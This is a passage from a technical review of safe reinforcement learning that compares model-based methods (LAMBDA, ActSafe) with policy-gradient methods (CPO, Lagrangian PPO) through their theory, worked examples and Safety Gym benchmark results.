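$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23 .$$

If 5% of models are optimistic, it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If success requires optimism in two separate regions of the state space, and 5% of models are optimistic in each, independently, only 0.25% are optimistic in both, and five samples have about a 1.2% chance of including one. Hallucinated control avoids this drop because it can choose the favourable side of the confidence band in each region.

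The same calculation applies to constraint violations. If 5% of models predict that a policy will break the limit, five samples miss all of them 77% of the time. LAMBDA draws new samples at each of its 100 updates per episode, so about 23 of these updates would include a model that predicts the violation. But the highest of five sampled costs is not a reliable upper bound on the true cost. If the posterior is accurate, the true cost of a fixed policy exceeds all five sampled costs with probability 1/6, because each of the six values is equally likely to be the highest. This probability can be greater for the policy that training selects, because training favours policies whose sampled costs happen to be low.

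As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. The agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel camera images and trained for one or two million steps per task. The limit on total cost was 25 per 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
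| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

The final policies met the cost limit on all six tasks, which none of the three model-free algorithms in the comparison did. During training, however, the average cost exceeded the limit on every task except PointPush1. As and colleagues acknowledge that how to satisfy the constraint while learning remains an open question.

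On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, LAMBDA failed because the box blocked the robot's view. It learned the task safely once the box was made partly transparent. Measured relative to an unconstrained agent's reward, LAMBDA averaged 1.53 over the six tasks, and CPO, the strongest of the model-free algorithms, averaged 0.70. But this lead comes entirely from DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot has to learn to walk. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, though CPO broke the limit on all five.

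Taking the highest of the five estimates still helped. When As and colleagues averaged the five models instead, the agent found less safe and less rewarding policies and failed on PointButton1. Planning was the slowest part of the method. LAMBDA simulated 12 million steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps, and training for a million steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card, most of it spent on gradient steps.

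### ActSafe and safety during learning

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep cost within the limit in every episode. Its idealised algorithm starts from a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a policy that behaves almost like a safe one if the safe one's highest plausible cost is far enough below the limit to allow for the difference. From the safe set, the algorithm picks the policy whose trajectories pass through the most uncertain states, judged under the most favourable plausible dynamics. This reduces uncertainty about the safe policies, so their highest plausible costs fall and the set can grow. The algorithm ignores reward at first because the best policy may lie outside the safe set, and maximising reward within the set would not necessarily help the agent reach that policy. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximising reward.

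With high probability, every policy it plays meets the limit. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one the expanding set can reach. The number of episodes grows roughly as $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is now the number of steps in an episode. This growth is polynomial in $T$, not exponential, but $T^6$ is already 64 million for 20 steps.

The exponential factor disappears because the theorem assumes Gaussian noise with a known positive variance. If two models predict next states that are close together compared with the noise, their distributions overlap almost completely, and the agent's future is nearly the same under both. Each model error then adds to the total instead of being amplified at every later step. The bound gets worse as the noise shrinks and gives no guarantee for a deterministic system, which RHC-UCRL's theorem does cover.

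As and colleagues describe the idealised algorithm as "difficult to implement" for continuous states and actions. Their practical version no longer stores a safe set. It requires the highest plausible cost of each policy to stay within the limit, and approximates that cost by adding a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble. It then searches for a policy with a log barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the limit. In the example with "fast" and "slow", the barrier method maximises

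$$p + w\log(½ - p),$$

where $w$ is a small weight. The maximum is at $p = ½ - w$, slightly inside the limit. A method that starts from a safe policy and takes small enough steps therefore approaches the fair coin from the safe side instead of oscillating around it. But the barrier only keeps the cost that the model predicts within the limit. The real cost can still exceed it if the ensemble is overconfident. The practical version also departs from the theorem in the reward phase, where it maximises the most favourable reward instead of the least favourable one.

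With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored the pendulum and cart-pole tasks for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that ignored model uncertainty when predicting costs was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without a safety limit. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

For camera images, As and colleagues used ensembles of neural networks and gave the agent 200,000 warm-up steps in which it could break the limit without penalty, because they considered it impractical to keep a randomly initialised network safe without prior knowledge. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data and replaced the known safe policies that the theorem requires. Such data could come from a simulator or a supervised test site. After the warm-up, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA on the Safety Gym tasks but incurred much lower safety costs. On three further tasks,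 which gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that pursued only reward and broke the limit once.

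## Deep safe reinforcement learning: policy-gradient updates without a planner

Many deep learning methods for safe control have no model of the environment and never call a planner. They run the current policy, estimate how small changes to its parameters would affect reward and cost, and update the parameters accordingly. The best known are Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard way to train policy networks). Lagrangian methods dominate this kind of safe reinforcement learning, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). These policy-gradient methods can train neural networks to control simulated robots, but their guarantees are much weaker than those for OptCMDP.

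### One update of Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO discounts the future, so a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ before following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ straight away. For any new policy $\pi'$,

$$V_c^{\pi'} - V_c^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

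where $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that $\pi'$ visits. This is exact, but estimating it requires data from $\pi'$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$, from which the agent already has samples. They do the same for reward. The replacement is accurate only for small changes, so they limit the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one to $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

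Even this problem takes too much computation for a neural network with parameters $\theta$, so each update solves a simpler one:

1. Run the current policy. From the data, estimate its excess cost $x = V_c^{\pi_k} - b$, the gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$ of reward and cost, and the Fisher matrix $F$, which describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters.
2. Find the step $\Delta$ that maximises $g_r^\top\Delta$ subject to $x + g_c^\top\Delta \le 0$ and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \delta$. This problem is convex, and with one constraint its solution has a closed form.
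3. If no step in the trust region meets the linearised limit, ignore the reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest.
4. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. This is the line search.

In the example with "fast" and "slow", the best policy plays fast with probability ½. Suppose the probability $p$ of playing fast is a sigmoid of one parameter, the gradients are exact, $p$ starts at 0.4 and $\delta = 0.01$. CPO's first step raises $p$ to 0.471, the most the trust region allows. A full second step would raise it to 0.50007, slightly over the limit because the true cost curves away from its linear approximation, so the line search shortens the step. After that, $p$ stays close to ½ instead of oscillating around it. If $p$ starts at 0.9, CPO first takes six recovery steps, and seven successive policies break the limit before $p$ reaches ½.

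### One update of Lagrangian PPO

Lagrangian PPO doesn't solve a constrained problem at any stage:

1. Run the current policy, estimate its cost $\hat V_c$, and set $\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta(\hat V_c - b)]_+$.
2. Use two value networks to estimate the advantages for reward and cost, and combine them into $A_r - \lambda A_c$.
3. Take several gradient steps that make actions with a high combined advantage more likely. A clip removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%.

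OptPrimalDual-CMDP has the same structure in finite problems, but it evaluates policies exactly in an estimated model and adds bonuses for uncertainty. The multiplier can oscillate in both methods, whereas CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update.

| Part of the optimistic proof | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence set that contains the true model | none | none |
| Optimism | none | none |
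| Exact or certified maximiser | only for the linearised problem | none |
| Multiplier | solves the linearised problem | running total of estimated excess cost |

Without optimism, the agent finds new behaviour only through the randomness of its policy. Suppose a reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row between two actions. A uniformly random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes. A batch of 100,000 steps contains 5,000 of these 20-step episodes, so the chance that it includes a success is about 0.5%. In batches without a success, the estimated reward gradient is zero, so it does not move either method's policy towards the reward.

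The multiplier can also settle at a value that is right only for the behaviour the agent has found. If the example had a third action, "shortcut", with reward 2 and cost 0.2, always taking it would be optimal and within the limit of ½, so the best multiplier would be 0. But an agent that had almost stopped trying the shortcut would still face the choice between fast and slow, for which the best multiplier is 1. It could settle on choosing each half the time, earning ½ instead of 2, and would be unable to tell from its data that it was missing a better policy.

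### A bound larger than any possible cost

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how much an update can break the constraint. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. Replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$ causes an error of at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives

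$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}} \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound doesn't exclude any policy. Benchmarks usually limit the undiscounted total to 25 over 1,000 steps. Spread evenly, that is 0.025 per step, or a discounted total of 2.5. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600 and the highest possible total to 200.

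Reducing the excess to 2.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$ would require a $\delta$ of about $3\times10^{-8}$, which makes each step about 560 times shorter. In practice $\epsilon$ also shrinks with the step, because a policy has no expected advantage over itself. But the trust region limits only the average change, while $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon$ high. Achiam and colleagues knew that an update with a strict guarantee would take very small steps, and chose the trust region to allow larger ones.

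The bound holds for any policy that satisfies the cost condition and stays in the trust region, however little reward it earns, so it requires little of the optimiser. But the proof assumes exact advantages and costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis, notes that its own bounds and CPO's both leave out the error of estimating these from samples. CPO's guarantee on reward also requires the current policy to satisfy the cost limit, because it bounds the reward an update can lose by comparing the new policy with the option of keeping the current one.

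As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee about long-run averages. *ACPO* (2023) derives a separate worst-case bound for that case. It also uses a trust region, because solving for the exact optimal policy is impractical for large problems.

### Duality with a policy network

The strong duality theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* justifies Lagrangian methods. It reduces the constrained problem to minimising the convex function $d(\lambda)$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies. With one constraint, a learner that could compute $d(\lambda)$ and its slope would find the best multiplier to three digits in about ten rounds of bisection. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from "the relatively simple task of finding optimal dual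 variables".

However, every evaluation of $d(\lambda)$ is a reinforcement learning problem, and the argument needs its exact maximum. The zero-gap paper cautions that its theorem does not make the problem solvable in every case. If training stops at a local maximum, the score is below $d(\lambda)$ and may be below the constrained optimum, so it can no longer serve as an upper bound on that optimum. The multiplier update then also uses the cost of the wrong policy. A classical convergence proof for multiplier updates assumes that the policy learns on a much faster timescale, so that it has practically converged before the multiplier changes. Lagrangian PPO instead updates both after every batch.

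A network can express only some policies, so the duality gap may not be zero. Suppose a network can play fast only with probability 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The best permitted policy earns 0.45, but the minimum of $d(\lambda)$ is still ½, so the gap is 0.05. The gap shrinks with finer steps. This agrees with the theorem for parameterised policies, under which strong duality holds approximately if the policy class is rich enough. A large network may well be rich enough, but this doesn't help gradient ascent find the best policy in the class.

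Strong duality can also fail when the agent must plan for the worst of several plausible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies in an interval. The duality gap is zero if the interval is a single point, but it can be positive otherwise.

### A square-root rate for general policies

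Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization*, prove regret and violation bounds for a policy-gradient method without optimism. Their algorithm learns from a single long run. In each round it does the following:

1. Run the current policy for about $\log T$ steps without learning from them, so that the agent leaves any states it will not return to.
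2. Fit a linear value function for reward and another for cost.
3. Estimate the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix.
4. Move the policy along it and adjust the multiplier, which stays between 0 and $2/\xi$ for a safety margin $\xi$.

Consecutive samples from one run are correlated, so accurate estimates normally take long stretches of data. Satheesh and Aggarwal reduce the data needed by using multi-level Monte Carlo, which usually averages over a very short stretch, occasionally averages over a long one, and gives the long ones more weight to compensate. This matches the bias of an average over 1,024 consecutive samples with only about ten samples in expectation, but the variance is higher.

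After $T$ steps, regret and violation are both at most

$$\tilde O\Big(T\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}} + \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{app}}}\big) + C_{\text{tar}}^2\,C\sqrt T\Big).$$

The constants $C_{\text{tar}}$ and $C$ measure how long the agent takes to reach typical states. The policy error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ depends on how well the policy's parameters can follow the advantages, and the critic error $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ depends on how well linear functions fit the values. Both multiply $T$, so more data do not reduce their effect on the average loss. If each is 0.0025, together they add 0.1 per step, where the maximum reward per step is 1. The bound covers only weak violation.

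The result relies on its assumptions for much of what other algorithms get from optimism. The problem must be unichain, meaning that under every policy the agent ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. This excludes the earlier two-state problem if the agent can stay put forever. The unichain assumption is stricter than weak communication, so the result doesn't settle whether an efficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm exists for weakly communicating linear CMDPs. The policy class must also contain a strictly safe policy.

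The exploration assumption requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to stay above some $\mu > 0$ for every policy in the class. With the two actions fast and slow, the Fisher matrix is the single number $p(1-p)$, so $\mu = 0.09$ requires the agent to play each action at least 10% of the time. In larger problems, the matrix averages over the states that the policy visits, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero if a parameter affects only states that the policy never reaches. The assumption therefore guarantees that the agent always gets data about every parameter it might need to change.

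Satheesh and Aggarwal cite proofs that Gaussian policies and certain neural networks satisfy the Fisher condition. A plain ReLU network does not, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. They also say the policy error is often negligible for rich networks. Their example of a class with no policy error is a softmax policy with a separate table of scores for every state. But this class also fails the Fisher condition, because raising all the scores in a state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged.

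The theorem is compatible with Kane's hardness result because, in that problem, a linear critic can have a large error on the policies the agent plays.

### What the benchmarks measured

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The most complex robot, a simple humanoid, had 102 state variables. CPO held the constrained cost close to the limit in every task. The primal-dual method they compared it with usually met the limit in the end but often exceeded it during training. In most tasks, the cost that CPO constrained also included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as a safety factor. Without this addition, CPO came close to meeting the true limit, but less reliably.

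In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with 18 benchmark environments whose layouts change randomly in every episode. They recommend reporting the final policy's reward and cost, along with the average cost over all of training, because a policy can end up safe after thousands of accidents during training. In contrast to the 2017 comparison, CPO did poorly against Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, a related trust-region method. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had tried only two learning rates for the multiplier in their primal-dual baseline, so poor tuning may partly explain its weakness.

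A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), also ranks Lagrangian methods as the safest overall, ahead of CPO and related methods. The CPO-type methods kept their reward high but became less safe on robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplier in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They then compared the best fixed multiplier for a given limit with two automatic updates, the usual gradient update and the PID update from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). The PID update also responds to the current excess over the limit and its rate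 of change, to damp oscillation. The study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

The table gives average return and cost over the last 5% of training for the four navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each. Costs over the limit are in bold.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
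| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.3 / **11.4** | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / **15.6** |
| PointPush1, 10 | 0.9 / **11.9** | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / **10.7** |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** |
| PointButton1, 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / **26.7** | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| PointPush1, 25 | 5.0 / **28.1** | 4.4 / **25.4** | 5.5 / 20.4 |

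The average cost was over the limit in 11 of the 24 cases. Eight of these overshoots were smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, and the other three came from the PID update. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best across all tasks and limits. Their comparison doesn't test the full PID rule because they set its derivative term to zero, although Stooke and colleagues presented derivatives as the main novelty of their method.

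The best fixed multiplier is not a true optimum either. On PointButton1 with a limit of 25, the PID update achieved a higher reward than the best fixed multiplier while also meeting the limit. With exact maximisation, the right multiplier would achieve the highest reward possible within the limit, but here every result also depends on how well PPO trained the policy, which the sweep cannot measure.

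A multiplier tuned for one task is a poor guide to the right value for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and looks for the largest value up to which return stays above 75% of its unpenalized level. That limit is 1 in DarkRoom, a simple grid-like task, 10 in two of the robot tasks and 30 in two others. Achiam and colleagues found similar sensitivity in 2017 with a four-legged robot running in a circle, which incurred massive constraint costs under a fixed penalty of 1 but never learned to earn reward under a penalty of 5.

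Researchers are still working to reduce oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates have the form of special cases of its update. It reports fewer oscillations in simulation and leaves tests on real robots to future work.

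Average cost can also hide dangerous episodes. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 16.7 during training for Lagrangian TRPO. The cost was at least 51 in the worst 10% of episodes and at least 64 in the worst 1%. The PID version had a lower average, 13.7, but its cost was at least 83 in the worst 1% of episodes. The paper's method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can react as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for Lagrangian TRPO.

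### Estimated and true gradients

Both CPO and Lagrangian PPO depend on gradients estimated from samples. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy of such estimates for PPO and TRPO without constraints. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and measured its cosine similarity to estimates from about 2,000 pairs, a typical number in practice. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. On a simulated humanoid, the agents kept improving even though the similarity was low, fell as training progressed, and was in some cases zero or negative.

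High-dimensional geometry makes this less surprising. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient. An estimate with a similarity of 0.1 is therefore far better than chance, and many small steps along such estimates can add up to steady progress.

Meeting a cost limit requires more accuracy. At the limit, CPO looks for a step that leaves the estimated cost unchanged. If the estimated cost gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true one, a step perpendicular to the estimate can still have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.25} \approx 0.87$ with the true gradient, so it may point almost entirely towards higher cost. The line search may not detect this because it relies on the same samples. Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 to 100,000 samples, which should help considerably, but they still found that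 one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the true reward with the substitute function that the algorithms maximise. The two roughly agreed early in training, but later, steps that improved the substitute often reduced the true reward. With far more samples, agreement improved markedly for TRPO but not for PPO. The value networks fitted their training targets well, but their predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. They were still useful as baselines, since agents trained without one earned little more than a tenth of the reward.

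More accurate gradients do not always produce better policies. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compares training gradients with an approximation of the true gradient from ten million samples. It finds that on Reacher, a simulated arm, the configurations that performed better had less accurate gradients. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) reports that PPO solves a hopping task with noisy gradient estimates from about 2,000 samples, although improving the value network makes the estimates more consistent.

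Knowing the environment's structure can remove most of the noise in gradient estimates. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) differentiates through a simulator of queues. In most of its 10,080 settings, the gradient from a single simulated run had a similarity close to 1 with the true gradient, and it was consistently more accurate than a standard policy-gradient estimate from 1,000 runs. But even an exact gradient only gives the direction of local improvement from the current policy, so following it can lead to a local maximum.

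### Exploration, optimality and constraint satisfaction

A policy-gradient agent can lose reward because it never collected the data that would reveal a better policy, or because its updates failed to find the best policy its data support. It can also exceed the cost limit, during training or afterwards. The benchmarks measure cost directly, but final return doesn't separate the reward lost to poor exploration from the reward lost to poor optimisation. When PPO earns almost no reward on PointButton1 with a limit of 10, the cause could be either of these, or the limit could be too strict for any policy to earn much reward. An upper bound on the achievable reward would show whether the limit is the cause, but none of these methods provides one.

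Results on PointGoal1 give some evidence that the cost limit is not the only reason PPO gave up return. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, PPO with gradient updates earned a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 after 35 million steps. LAMBDA, which plans with five sampled models, earned 18.8 at a cost of 11.2 after at most two million steps on the Safety Gym version of the task. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions may differ in their details, and LAMBDA had a different cost limit and learned from camera images. Even if it holds up, it wouldn't show how much of the difference came from planning, since LAMBDA also collects different data and learns a model.

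Defenders of gradient methods can reply that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to such tasks. In experiments, CPO kept the cost near the limit even though its bound allowed the cost to exceed the limit by thousands, and agents improve with gradients that look almost useless. Robot tasks are also unlikely to resemble the hard problems of complexity theory, since a robot that moves a little closer to its goal often gets a little more reward. These are good reasons not to predict failure from the bounds. But they support confidence only on tasks similar to those researchers have tried, and the benchmark results vary widely between tasks and cost limits.

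Isolating the planner's contribution would require running two planners on the same data and estimates, varying only how well they solve the resulting problem. None of these experiments does this. *SafeDreamer* (2023) comes closest. It learns a model of the environment, and one variant plans online at each step while another trains a policy network in the background. But both planners are approximate, and the variants also handle the multiplier differently. Curi and colleagues' pendulum experiments compared ways of exploring, so they provide evidence about optimism rather than exact planning.

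A finite problem would allow a cleaner test because a linear programme can solve it exactly. Researchers could freeze a set of estimates, solve the optimistic problem once with the linear programme and once with gradient steps on a policy network, and measure the difference in reward and cost. Repeating this throughout training would show whether the planning error shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, as the regret bound requires, or levels off. The result might not carry over to robots with continuous states, but it would measure a loss that researchers cannot isolate with current benchmarks.
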